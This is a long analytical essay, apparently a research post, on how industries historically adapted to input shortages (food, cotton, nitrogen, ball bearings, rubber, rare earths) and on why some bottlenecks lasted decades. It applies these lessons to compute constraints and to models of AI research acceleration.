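Rosenberg and Hughes explain how people invent ways around a shortage, but the economist Mancur Olson argued that they often don't have to invent anything. In a 1963 book, he asked why Britain had avoided famine in the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars, though it depended more on trade than any other country. His answer, according to a column on the economics site VoxEU, was that no good is essential in all its uses. In Olson's words, it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury". Wheat, for example, is a necessity for making bread but much less of one for fattening chickens.

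Before the Second World War, Britain imported nearly two-thirds of its calories. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half their rate in the war's first nine months, yet the average person still consumed about as many calories as before. Farmers ploughed up pasture to grow wheat and potatoes, which feed far more people per acre than livestock does. Millers turned 85% of each grain into flour instead of about 73%, which gave 16% more flour from the same wheat. The government rationed meat, butter and sugar but never had to ration bread or potatoes during the war.

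This made people's diets duller, and officials at the time were less confident than Olson. In spring 1941 the Ministry of Food thought supplies were inadequate and saw signs of malnutrition, though the evidence was never clear enough to tell whether it was right. But death rates among children and adult civilians were lower in 1942 than in 1939.

Germany's experience in the First World War also supports Olson. Germany, not Britain, ran short of food, even though it grew about 80% of its own in 1914 and Britain grew about 35%. Germany's economy was less flexible, and the army took so many men and horses that farm output collapsed.

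Olson didn't think substitution could solve every shortage. He thought it worked in a rich economy, where most goods have many inessential uses, and when the interruption was only partial, leaving enough for the essential ones. By that standard, OpenAI and Anthropic have some room to adapt, since they can still buy compute from less urgent users. A company that already uses nearly all its chips for important research has much less to gain from substitution.

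### Cotton: a shortage that moved

In early eighteenth-century Britain, a hand spinner made one thread at a time, so a weaver needed yarn from several spinners. John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 let the weaver send the thread across the loom by pulling a cord, which made weaving much faster. As cotton weavers adopted it, mostly from the 1750s, yarn became even scarcer.

Three machines ended the shortage of yarn. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, invented around 1764, spun several threads at once. Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, ran on water power, and Samuel Crompton's mule of 1779 combined features of the jenny and the water frame. A hand spinner in India needed roughly 50,000 hours to turn 100 pounds of cotton into yarn. An early mule cut this to about 2,000 hours, and by the mid-1790s a larger mule with some powered movements needed only about 300.

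Now there was more yarn than weavers could use. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but it worked badly, and Britain still had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813. For a generation, manufacturers got around the shortage of weaving capacity by hiring more handloom weavers. Their number rose above 200,000, and at first they earned unusually good wages. After other inventors improved the power loom, the number in use rose quickly to about 100,000 by 1833, and the handloom weavers' earnings collapsed.

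New machines sometimes relieved one shortage but led to another. Mule spinning required great skill, which gave the spinners leverage to strike. In 1825 Manchester manufacturers asked the engineer Richard Roberts for help, and he invented a mule that needed much less skill to operate. Faster spinning also increased the demand for raw cotton. After Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 made it easy to remove the seeds, American planters met that demand by greatly expanding slavery.

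Arkwright said he and his partners had spent more than £12,000 over more than five years before making any profit. Parliament gave Cartwright £10,000 in 1809 in recognition of his loom, which had never made him rich.

Rosenberg notes that historians of the cotton industry almost always tell this story of alternating imbalances. But a shortage can attract inventors for decades before one of them succeeds. More than 30 years separated the flying shuttle from the jenny, and about as many separated Cartwright's patent from the widespread use of power looms.

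### Nitrogen: fifteen years from warning to factory

Crops need nitrogen. Air is mostly nitrogen, but its atoms are bound in pairs too tightly for plants to use. Nineteenth-century farmers relied on manure, on crops such as clover whose root bacteria can split the pairs, and increasingly on nitrate mined in Chile. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that by the 1930s the world would not grow enough wheat unless chemists learned to "fix" nitrogen from the air, or turn it into a compound that plants can absorb.

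Chemists had two working methods by 1905. One used an electric arc and the other made a compound called cyanamide, but both needed so much electricity that they suited places with cheap hydropower. The German chemist Fritz Haber tried to combine nitrogen directly with hydrogen to make ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

Four molecules of nitrogen and hydrogen gas become two of ammonia, so high pressure increases the yield. Low temperatures do too, but they make the reaction very slow. Haber therefore needed a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. In 1909 he showed a small apparatus that produced ammonia continuously at nearly 200 times atmospheric pressure.

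Carl Bosch and his colleagues at the chemical company BASF took four more years to build a factory around Haber's method. Haber's best catalyst was osmium, one of the rarest metals, so they ran thousands of tests before settling on iron with small amounts of other substances. Their first steel reactors burst because hot hydrogen at high pressure weakened the steel by removing its carbon. Bosch lined the reactors with soft iron, which contains almost no carbon, and drilled small holes in the outer steel to release hydrogen that passed through the lining. The first plant opened at Oppau in September 1913.

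There was no shortage of nitrate when BASF's Oppau plant began fixing nitrogen in 1913. Chile was exporting more nitrate than ever, but a large market and fear of a future shortage were enough to attract investment. The actual shortage came a year later, when a British blockade cut Germany off from Chile in the First World War. Oppau had been running for nearly a year when the war began, and the blockade mainly made BASF expand the plant, although Rosenberg says that the Germans perfected nitrogen fixation in response to the shortage.

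Germany got through the first months of the First World War partly on nitrate captured in the port of Antwerp, and farmers received less fertiliser so that the army could have more explosives. By May 1915 BASF was turning ammonia into nitrate on a large scale. In 1916 it began building a much bigger ammonia plant at Leuna, which produced its first ammonia 11 months later. BASF could expand this quickly only because Haber and Bosch had solved the hard problems before the war.

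### Ball bearings: a shortage that hardly mattered

In 1943 American planners looked for an input that Germany couldn't do without and chose ball bearings. Almost every vehicle, aircraft and machine tool contained them, and factories around the town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's supply. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) describes what happened, based on German records and interviews with the officials who had run the industry.

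On 17 August, 200 bombers attacked Schweinfurt, and 36 of them didn't return. In September, bearing production there fell to 35% of its earlier level. If factories elsewhere kept up their output, Germany had lost about a third of its bearing supply. A second raid in October also did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers. They couldn't sustain such losses and stayed away for four months.

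During the pause in the raids, Germany gave one official unlimited priority over workers and materials, and he moved production to smaller sites. The move was easier because the raids had damaged the buildings far more than the machines inside. Manufacturers drew on large stocks of ball bearings and redesigned equipment to use other types. According to VoxEU, Olson found that many products had contained ball bearings where plain bearings, which are simple sleeves with no moving parts, would have worked as well.

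Despite further attacks, output had returned to its earlier level by autumn 1944. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production. The recovery took workers and materials from other uses, and its full effect is harder to judge because nobody added up what those uses lost. Germany could spare the workers and materials partly because it didn't fully mobilise until late in the war. Many factories worked only one shift a day, and relatively few women had industrial jobs.

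The Allies had far more success against oil. Germany's synthetic fuel plants, which made petrol from coal, averaged 310,000 tons a month when the attacks on them began in May 1944. The heaviest raids came after the Allied landings in France in June, and by September monthly output had fallen to 17,000 tons. As many as 350,000 people worked on repairs, and they often restarted a plant within days, but this time the bombers came back. They attacked Leuna, which by then made synthetic fuel as well as ammonia, 22 times, and the plant averaged 9% of its capacity between the first raid and the end of the war.

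Germany tried the same methods with oil as with bearings, but the oil plants were too large and complex to split up, and the raids never stopped long enough for a full recovery. Germany used up almost all its fuel stocks in about six months. By early 1945, 1,200 German tanks facing the Russians at the Vistula couldn't move for lack of petrol.

The same raids also show that diverting supply from less urgent uses has a limit. The fuel plants also made most of Germany's nitrogen, and national output fell from about 75,000 tons a month to 20,000 during 1944. Farms had been receiving 54% of the nitrogen, so by cutting them off completely, the government could keep other users fully supplied until output fell to about 35,000 tons a month. After that, the supply of explosives fell too, and factories started to fill shells partly with rock salt.

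### Synthetic rubber: a known process, built at speed

The United States used about 775,000 tons of rubber in 1941, and almost all of it came from Southeast Asia. Within a few months of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December, Japan controlled most of that supply. Tyres, hoses, seals and cable insulation all needed rubber, and the United States had very little capacity to make synthetic rubber.

The United States had a rubber stockpile, which in mid-1942 still held about 580,000 tons, or nine months' supply at the 1941 rate of use. To make it last, the government rationed tyres from January 1942. It later rationed petrol nationwide, even where petrol was plentiful, and set a national speed limit of 35 miles per hour, because people who drove less and more slowly wore out fewer tyres. Manufacturers also recycled old rubber.

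Chemists at the German company IG Farben had already made a usable synthetic rubber around 1929 from butadiene, a gas, and styrene, a liquid. Germany was producing it commercially by the late 1930s. The American oil company Standard Oil of New Jersey had acquired rights to the process, and in December 1941 the US government arranged for the oil and rubber companies to share their patents and research. The companies agreed on a single recipe instead of waiting for a better one.

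The government paid about $700 million for some 50 plants and hired private companies to run them. It also paid for two ways of making butadiene. Making it from petroleum was expected to be cheaper, but those plants took longer to build. Making it from alcohol cost several times as much, but the alcohol plants supplied most of the butadiene in 1943 and 1944.

| Year | US synthetic rubber output (tons, approximate) | Change from the year before |
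|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 8,000 | – |
| 1942 | 22,000 | 2.7× |
| 1943 | 230,000 | 10× |
| 1944 | 760,000 | 3.3× |
| 1945 | 820,000 | 1.1× |

Replacing the lost rubber imports took about two and a half years. The synthetic rubber overheated in heavy truck tyres, so their makers still had to mix in natural rubber from the stockpile. Rosenberg rightly lists the programme among the cases where the loss of a supplier led to new research, but the companies mostly had to scale up and improve a method that Germany had already used for several years.

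A substitute can also have its own bottlenecks. Germany relied on synthetic rubber throughout the war, but its largest rubber plant got its hydrogen from Leuna, so when the bombers stopped Leuna, the rubber plant stopped too. By the end of 1944, German rubber production was about a sixth of its wartime peak.

### Rare earths: high prices and smaller magnets

Rare earths are 17 metals with unusual magnetic and optical properties. Two of them, neodymium and dysprosium, go into the strong magnets in electric cars and hard drives. In 2010 China mined more than 95% of the world's supply and cut its export quotas by about 40%. That September, Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near islands that both countries claim, and Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stalled.

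China denied that it had imposed an embargo, and Japanese customs data show no clear drop. Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, nonetheless believe that China tried to stop exports. They note that Japan handles so little rare earth by weight that one small ship with a partly smuggled cargo could have met much of its demand. China resumed exports once Japan released the captain, so the embargo was too short to test how long Japanese manufacturers could have held out. The quotas lasted longer and affected every foreign buyer. By mid-2011 the prices of some rare earths had risen more than tenfold.

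Stockpiles helped less than they could have because buyers wanted to keep them, and hoarding during a shortage makes the material even scarcer. Santoku, a Japanese rare-earth company, had saved a year's supply of waste from magnet grinding, which it could recycle when prices rose. According to Gholz and Hughes, its customers asked it to build a two-year reserve instead of using what it had.

Japanese companies did better at reducing the amount they needed. By 2013 Hitachi Metals was making motor magnets with less dysprosium, but Toyota did not announce a magnet without some of the scarcest rare earths until 2018. The American Geosciences Institute reports a US Defense Department finding that world demand for rare earths fell 11.8% between 2010 and 2013. Some of that fall was unrelated to the embargo. For example, LED lamps were replacing fluorescent ones, which needed more yttrium.

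New supply took longer and proved a risky investment. Japanese investors put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company, in 2011. Lynas had tripled its production by early 2014, but prices had fallen sharply by then, and it needed more help from Japan to survive. Molycorp, which had reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California, went bankrupt in 2015. The United States also challenged China's restrictions at the World Trade Organization in March 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements*. The United States won the case in 2014, and China abolished the quotas the next year.

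*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* argues that China's export restrictions may have helped the foreign industries that used rare earths by prompting so much innovation in them. A similar policy had once backfired on Japan. After taking control of Formosa (now Taiwan) in 1895, Japan tried to exploit the island's near-monopoly of natural camphor, which, as Rosenberg recounts, encouraged chemists to find a synthetic version. But foreign industries still depended on Chinese rare earths after the crisis. When China restricted exports again in April 2025, some car factories abroad had to stop production within weeks.

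### Months or years?

The table brings the five cases together. All five ended in success, which makes adaptation look easier than a wider sample would.

| Case | What was short | What replaced it | How long it took | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British cotton | Yarn, then weaving | Spinning machines, then more hand weavers and power looms | About 30 years or more for each | Over £12,000 before Arkwright made a profit; the hand weavers' livelihoods |
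| Fixed nitrogen | Chilean nitrate, at first only in forecasts | Ammonia made from air | 15 years to the first plant; under a year to build a larger one | Years of testing and burst reactors; less fertiliser in wartime |
| German ball bearings | About a third of output | Stocks, plain bearings, scattered factories | Weeks to months; about a year for full output | Workers and materials from other uses |
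| American rubber | Nearly all imports | Stocks, rationing, synthetic rubber | About two and a half years | About $700 million; tyre and petrol rationing |
| Rare earths | Chinese exports | Leaner magnets, new mines | One to three years, longer for some magnets | Prices up more than tenfold; failed mining investments |

Stockpiles are available immediately, but they only help temporarily. The American stockpile lasted long enough for rubber factories to be built, while Germany's fuel reserve ran out before the country could protect its refineries. AI developers can't stockpile much. Electricity is hard to store in large amounts, and stored chips lose value as better ones come out. Memory stockpiles are more useful, and Huawei has relied on them.

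Governments and companies can move supply from less urgent uses to more urgent ones within weeks, and doing so was the main reason Britain didn't starve. How much they can move depends on how much the less urgent users have, as German nitrogen shows. Memory makers are doing the same thing when they switch production from memory for phones to memory for AI chips.

Redesign can take only months if a substitute already exists. German engineers knew how to use plain bearings before they had to. Magnets with less dysprosium took years because they needed new materials. Much of DeepSeek's work on V3 was closer to the bearings example, because it combined and improved methods that other researchers had already invented.

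A new process brings the largest and most lasting gain, but for both synthetic rubber and ammonia it depended on years of earlier research. American companies replaced natural rubber in under three years because German chemists had found a substitute more than a decade before. In the 1890s, a company could not have built an ammonia plant in two years, however much it spent, because nobody knew which catalyst to use or how to keep the reactor from bursting. A laboratory with only a rough idea for training large models with little experimental compute is in a similar position to chemists in the 1890s.

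Money helped in every case. High prices made it worth developing magnets that used less of the scarce material, and they attracted people to handloom weaving. In wartime, governments paid for plants that private investors would have thought too risky, and they could order other users to give up workers and materials. As Rosenberg notes, producers of a substitute also knew that a market for it existed, which removed one of the usual risks of invention. AI developers have that advantage and plenty of money, but their suppliers have little of the slack that helped Germany. SK hynix, for example, already runs its factories day and night, so it can't add a second shift.

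### Replacing a supply and multiplying it

In most of these cases, people had to restore an earlier level of output. Britain needed about as many calories in 1942 as in 1938, and American rubber production levelled off in 1945 because it had replaced the lost imports. Cotton is the exception because its output kept growing, though slowly by the standards of AI. British mills used about 7 million pounds of raw cotton in 1780 and 52 million in 1800, doubling their consumption about every seven years. The world's stock of AI compute, at its trend growth of 3.3-fold a year, doubles about every seven months.

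At that pace, a single adjustment doesn't last long. Suppose demand for a scarce part doubles every seven months while its supply stays fixed. If engineers find a way to use a third less of it in each product, as Germany had to do with ball bearings, the saving covers about four months of growth. Halving the amount covers seven. With no new supply, a stockpile equal to six months of use at the starting rate would last less than five months. If a factory takes two years to build and makes as much as the whole industry did when construction began, it will meet less than a tenth of demand on the day it opens.

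Developers who want to keep growing at this rate without more hardware would therefore have to keep finding improvements, whereas the engineers who replaced ball bearings or rubber did not have to repeat their success every few months. Developers have been halving the compute needed for a given capability about every eight months, according to the middle estimates of algorithmic progress. That is nearly fast enough, but their compute was also growing during that time.

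## Which past bottlenecks lasted for decades, and why?

Some industries took far longer than rubber or ball bearing makers to get around a limit, even though they had able engineers and customers willing to pay. In a few cases the limit is still there.

### Electric factories

Edison's companies opened their first central power stations in the early 1880s, and a factory first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. But in 1900 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machines, according to figures from the economic historian Paul David cited in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Motors took roughly another two decades to reach half of factory power (David 1990). David wanted to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the late 1980s.

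*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the system that electric motors replaced. A steam engine or water wheel turned a long steel shaft under the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The whole network turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, even when the work called for a different order.

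At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. The largest gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and shut down one section without stopping the rest.

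Most of these gains required a new factory. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) argues that adoption was slow largely because scrapping a serviceable steam-powered plant was unprofitable. Electricity also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914, when utilities built larger power stations and linked them over wider areas. In the 1920s companies invested heavily in new plants, and electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%.

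Productivity growth in American manufacturing then jumped. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the labour and capital used, had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. By Devine's figures, output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about 50% in the next ten years.

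Electricity wasn't the only cause of the surge in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use labour more efficiently. *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2002) dates most of the American acceleration to 1906–24, after removing the effects of booms and slumps. It finds later accelerations in Britain and Japan but none in Germany. The forty-year delay in adopting motors is therefore better established than the claim that motors caused the surge.

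### Vacuum tubes and batteries

Factory owners in 1900 could already buy electric motors, but engineers working on electronics and electric cars had to wait for a component that didn't yet exist.

Vacuum tubes amplified signals and switched currents in radios, telephone networks and the first computers. Each tube had a heated part inside an airless glass bulb, so it was bulky, used a lot of power and eventually burned out. *Bottlenecks* (Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, 2024) describes tubes and electromechanical switches as a clear bottleneck through the 1950s.

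The unreliability of vacuum tubes limited computers most severely, because one failed tube could spoil a calculation. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, had about 18,000 tubes. Its engineers ran them well below their rated power, which cut failures to about one every two days. At the same failure rate per tube, a computer with 100 times as many tubes would have failed about every half hour.

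Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, built the first transistor in 1947. A transistor does the same job as a vacuum tube, but in a piece of solid material with no filament to heat up or burn out. Early transistors were expensive and unreliable, so most computer makers adopted them only around the end of the 1950s, about half a century after the invention of the amplifying tube. Better tubes could never have led to today's chips, which hold billions of transistors.

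Batteries held back electric cars for even longer. In 1900 more than a third of the cars made in the United States were electric, but their lead-acid batteries stored only about 10 to 20 watt-hours per kilogram. At that density, a 60-kilowatt-hour battery for a modern electric car would weigh three to six tonnes, compared with under 400 kilograms for a lithium-ion one.

Acemoglu and colleagues write that inventors developed the lithium-ion battery in 1973 and refined it in the 1980s. The 1997 Toyota Prius still used an older nickel-based battery, and only to assist its petrol engine. Lithium-ion batteries first sold commercially in camcorders, phones and laptops, whose buyers would pay far more per unit of stored energy than car buyers. Prices fell as production grew, dropping roughly 90% after 2010, and electric cars became a mass product a century after their first success.

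A better motor or lighter body could extend an electric car's range only a little if the battery was poor. Most people didn't experience the battery problem as a shortage because petrol cars met their needs, so carmakers spent most of the twentieth century improving petrol cars instead.

### Airliners that stopped getting faster

The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at 550 to 600 miles per hour, and today's airliners fly at about the same speed. Engineers know how to build faster ones. Concorde carried about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it was never a commercial success, and only 14 entered airline service.

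Near the speed of sound, air piles up in front of an aircraft and drag rises steeply. At cruising speed, Concorde's wings produced about seven units of lift for each unit of drag, while a Boeing 747's produced about 17. Concorde therefore needed more than twice as much thrust per tonne, and it weighed about twice as much per seat, so it burned several times as much fuel per passenger.

Supersonic aircraft also produce a loud boom along their whole route. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* uses the 1973 American ban on commercial supersonic flight as an example of politics blocking a technology. The ban closed many possible routes, and in 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it. But the ban can't fully explain why supersonic travel stayed rare, since airlines could always have flown supersonic over the Atlantic and few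 wanted to at Concorde's costs.

Aircraft makers instead built larger planes that could fly further without stopping, and new models now use roughly half as much fuel per passenger as those of the late 1960s. Flying became much cheaper, which most passengers valued more than a shorter flight.

### Moore's law: a steady pace at a rising cost

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held for decades, but sustaining it took more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimates how many researchers the chip industry's research spending could employ by dividing that spending by the wages of skilled workers. The number was about 18 times as high in 2014 as in the early 1970s, while chip density was improving at about the same rate both times.

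If progress is proportional to research effort, a chip industry that still had only its 1971 workforce in 2014 would have needed 36 years for the next doubling of transistor counts, instead of two. In this sense, chipmakers got around their bottlenecks, but each doubling took more work than the last. A chart of transistor counts shows a smooth line and doesn't reveal this extra work.

A forecast of such a trend depends on how long the effort behind it can keep growing. An 18-fold rise over 43 years is about 7% a year, which a growing chip industry could afford. OpenAI's compute spending on research and development grew about 1.8-fold in 2025, to a projected $9 billion. At that rate it would rise 18-fold in about five years, to roughly $170 billion, and pass $3 trillion in ten years. If OpenAI needs that growth just to maintain its pace, a lack of money will stop it much sooner than it stopped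 the chipmakers. But some of the extra spending presumably buys faster progress, and nobody outside the company knows what share.

Until the early 2000s, each generation of processors ran at a higher clock speed, meaning more steps per second. That growth nearly stopped when chips became too hot. The fastest desktop processors ran at about 3.8 billion cycles a second in 2004 and run at about 6 billion today, an increase that would have taken a year or two on the old trend. Manufacturers instead put several processors on each chip, and programmers had to rewrite their software to divide the work among them. Programs that can't be divided gained little, but neural networks gained enormously because they consist mostly of multiplications that can run side by side.

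### Uneven suppliers and slow productivity growth

Individual cases can't show how much bottlenecks hold back a whole economy. Acemoglu and colleagues looked for this effect in data on 462 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2007. They wanted to explain why productivity grew so slowly while computers and electronics improved so fast.

Their idea is that an industry can innovate only if all its important inputs improve. A carmaker with better software and sensors but the same old batteries can't build a much better electric car. They tested this with an equation that has roughly the following form:

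industry's TFP growth = a + b × average TFP growth of its suppliers − c × variance of its suppliers' TFP growth

The variance measures how much productivity growth differs among an industry's suppliers. If an industry buys equally from two suppliers whose productivity grows by 3% a year, the variance is zero. If one supplier's productivity grows by 1% and the other's by 5%, the average is the same but the variance is higher. According to the estimates, an industry with twice the variance grows about 0.9 percentage points a year more slowly.

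The variance rose considerably. If it had stayed at its 1977–87 level, manufacturing productivity would have grown slightly faster in 1997–2007 than in the previous two decades, instead of considerably slower. The slowest suppliers included makers of pharmaceuticals, basic inorganic chemicals and electronic connectors. In another calculation, manufacturing productivity grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster if the ten fastest-growing industries improve 20% more slowly and the slower half of industries improve enough to keep the average unchanged.

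This correlation could have other causes, such as a shock that hits both an industry and its suppliers, making progress uneven across the suppliers and slow in the industry. To reduce this risk, Acemoglu and colleagues also used a measure of supplier variance based on technological opportunities outside the United States and got very similar results. They found the same pattern in patents, where prices can't distort the measurement, and the result didn't depend only on computers and electronics.

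David's account of factories suggests an objection that is harder to rule out. When a technology such as computing arrives, its makers improve quickly, which raises the variance among suppliers. Their customers spend years reorganising to use it, which lowers measured productivity for a time. Uneven suppliers and slow growth would then appear together even if no lagging input were blocking innovation. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute describes the findings as "not yet conclusive" and says it is still an open question whether markets tend to clear such bottlenecks or make them worse.

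### Weak links in automation

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model production as a large set of tasks, each done by people or machines. They assume that the tasks are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, so the tasks that improve slowly are weak links that limit total output.

They first had to find out how many tasks machines had taken over. They asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each of several sectors and to estimate how far each was automated in each decade. For American private business as a whole, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. From this and official statistics, they calculated that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. The results fit together in one equation:

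TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machines' productivity growth − people's productivity growth)

With a baseline of −0.1% and an average capital share of 0.35, this gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year, which matches the actual figure.

They then imagined that automation had stopped in 1950, while machines kept improving at tasks already automated. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and further improvement would hardly have mattered. At least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Computers have followed a similar pattern. The number of transistors on a chip has risen about 50-million-fold since the 1970s, yet computers' share of business income peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3%.

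The same logic limits what AI can do for the economy if it masters only some tasks. If machines did a set of tasks infinitely well, and those tasks had accounted for a share s of the economy, output would rise by this factor:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| σ | Software automated (s = 2%) | Half of all labour automated (s = one third) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

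Jones and Tonetti favour the top row, where even infinitely good and free cognitive work would make the economy less than a fifth larger. In one simulation, where automation continues much as before, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be on a steady trend. In another, where machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) likewise argues that the large gains will come only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

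The historical result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of automation, a method that Jones and Tonetti call heroic. If the true rate of automation was half the estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the evidence that automation drove growth largely disappears. The result also depends on σ. Freezing automation would have reduced productivity growth by at least 57% if σ is 0.1 and by 134% if it is 0.5, which means productivity would have fallen. The paper is still a draft, and its numbers keep changing. An earlier version had incomes 19% higher in 2060, and the February abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) gave a minimum gap of 5 points, on a slightly different definition, where the March version has 3.

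Other critics accept the history but dispute the forecast. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would aim their research at the tasks holding them back. He also notes that the model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and that it treats AI as machinery, though AI may come to resemble a fast-growing population of workers. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come much earlier and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040.

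Coey's first objection is the most important for bottlenecks. How quickly research can remove a bottleneck depends on the bottleneck itself, and the model can't predict that from the size of the incentive. Companies do aim research at whatever holds them back, as the British cotton industry did, but carmakers had a strong incentive to find a better battery in 1910 and took most of a century to get one.

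### The shortages nobody remembers

Most arguments about bottlenecks rely on a biased sample of examples, because history books record the shortages that someone solved, along with the solution and its inventor. When a shortage goes unsolved, people buy something else and companies move into other products, and after a while it no longer looks like a shortage. Few airline passengers today, for example, think of their flight as slowed by a bottleneck.

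Suppose 100 industries run short of something important and 30 of them find a way around it within ten years. If historians describe 24 of those 30 but only 7 of the other 70, a reader will find 31 cases with a success rate of 77%, even though the true rate is 30%.

The bias can also favor long-lasting bottlenecks, because engineers solve many small shortages so quickly that nobody writes about them. Germany's recovery from the ball-bearing raids is well known mainly because the United States sent investigators to study the bombing. Economists who want to explain slow growth look for limits that lasted. The bottlenecks in this section are no more typical than the ones that were solved quickly.

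A fair sample of past bottlenecks would have to start from lists that people made before they knew the outcome. Governments have published lists of critical materials since the early twentieth century. From the 1990s until 2016, the chip industry published roadmaps that marked in red the problems nobody yet knew how to solve in production. A researcher could follow every item on such a list and record when it stopped limiting output, what that cost, and whether the industry met its original goal or settled for another.

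The researcher would also have to count the unsolved shortages. If five of ten shortages are solved after an average of three years and the other five are still unsolved after 20, looking only at the solved ones would make adaptation appear to take three years, even though half the shortages lasted at least 20. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and their statistical methods would work here too.

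### What kept the lasting cases stuck

Without such a sample, the cases can only suggest which features matter. Three of them involved physical limits that money and reorganisation could not remove. Tubes burned out, lead-acid batteries were heavy, and drag rose near the speed of sound. Overcoming each limit required a different device, and nobody could predict when someone would invent it. Most of AI's hardware shortages are not like this, since companies know how to make more memory and generate more power. The closest parallel is the research problem of predicting a much larger model's behaviour from small training runs. Whether this is possible depends on how neural networks work, and a laboratory can't settle the question by spending more.

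Factories electrified slowly because owners waited for their old plants to wear out. AI companies have much less old equipment. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of the chips in use at the end of each year are less than a year old, so a better design can spread through most of the stock within two years. But chip factories and power stations last for decades, and their owners will be slower to replace them.

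Factory owners also had to change many things at once. Unit drive brought little benefit without cheap electricity, a new building and a new layout, and no single company controlled all of these. An AI laboratory controls its own models, code and experiments and can change them together. Adopting a method that needed a new kind of chip would be much harder, because the laboratory would depend on chip designers, TSMC, memory makers and software developers to adapt at about the same time.

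In several cases people also had an acceptable alternative. Steam engines still ran, petrol cars worked well, and passengers liked cheap tickets, so there was less pressure to remove the limit. AI could follow this pattern if larger training runs stopped being worth their cost. Developers would compete to make existing abilities cheaper and more reliable, as aircraft makers did with the jet. Prices would keep falling and use would keep growing, even if the most capable models barely improved.

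## What do forecasts say when bottlenecks and adaptation are both counted?

Forecasters disagree about how far scarce compute, slow experiments and harder-to-find ideas will hold back AI systems that help build their successors. One reason is that they assume that different inputs stay fixed.

### A loop with three links

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It needn't become an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. In their model, progress keeps accelerating if three elasticities multiply to more than 1:

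return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The first number is again r, the return to research, measured in doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative research effort. The second is how much a more capable AI system adds to research effort, and the third is how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient. The product of the three is the ratio of the efficiency gain after one pass around the loop to the small gain that started it.

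They set r to 1 because efficiency, staff and experimental compute had each grown about threefold a year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across released models, each doubling of training compute is associated with about 4.5 more points, so the third number is 6.5 (4.5 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). They assume that doubling efficiency raises capability as much as doubling compute.

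With these values, the second number must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each ECI point must make research at least about 15% more productive. A 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points. At 15% a point, that makes research 1% more productive, which eventually raises efficiency by another 1%.

The best available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If 16 points produced that fourfold gain, each point raised productivity by about 9%, and the loop's strength was 0.56. The loop would reach the threshold only if the same 16 points had raised productivity roughly tenfold.

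With a loop strength of 0.56, a 1% gain leads to another 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. But each extra gain is smaller than the last, so progress can't keep accelerating without more people or chips.

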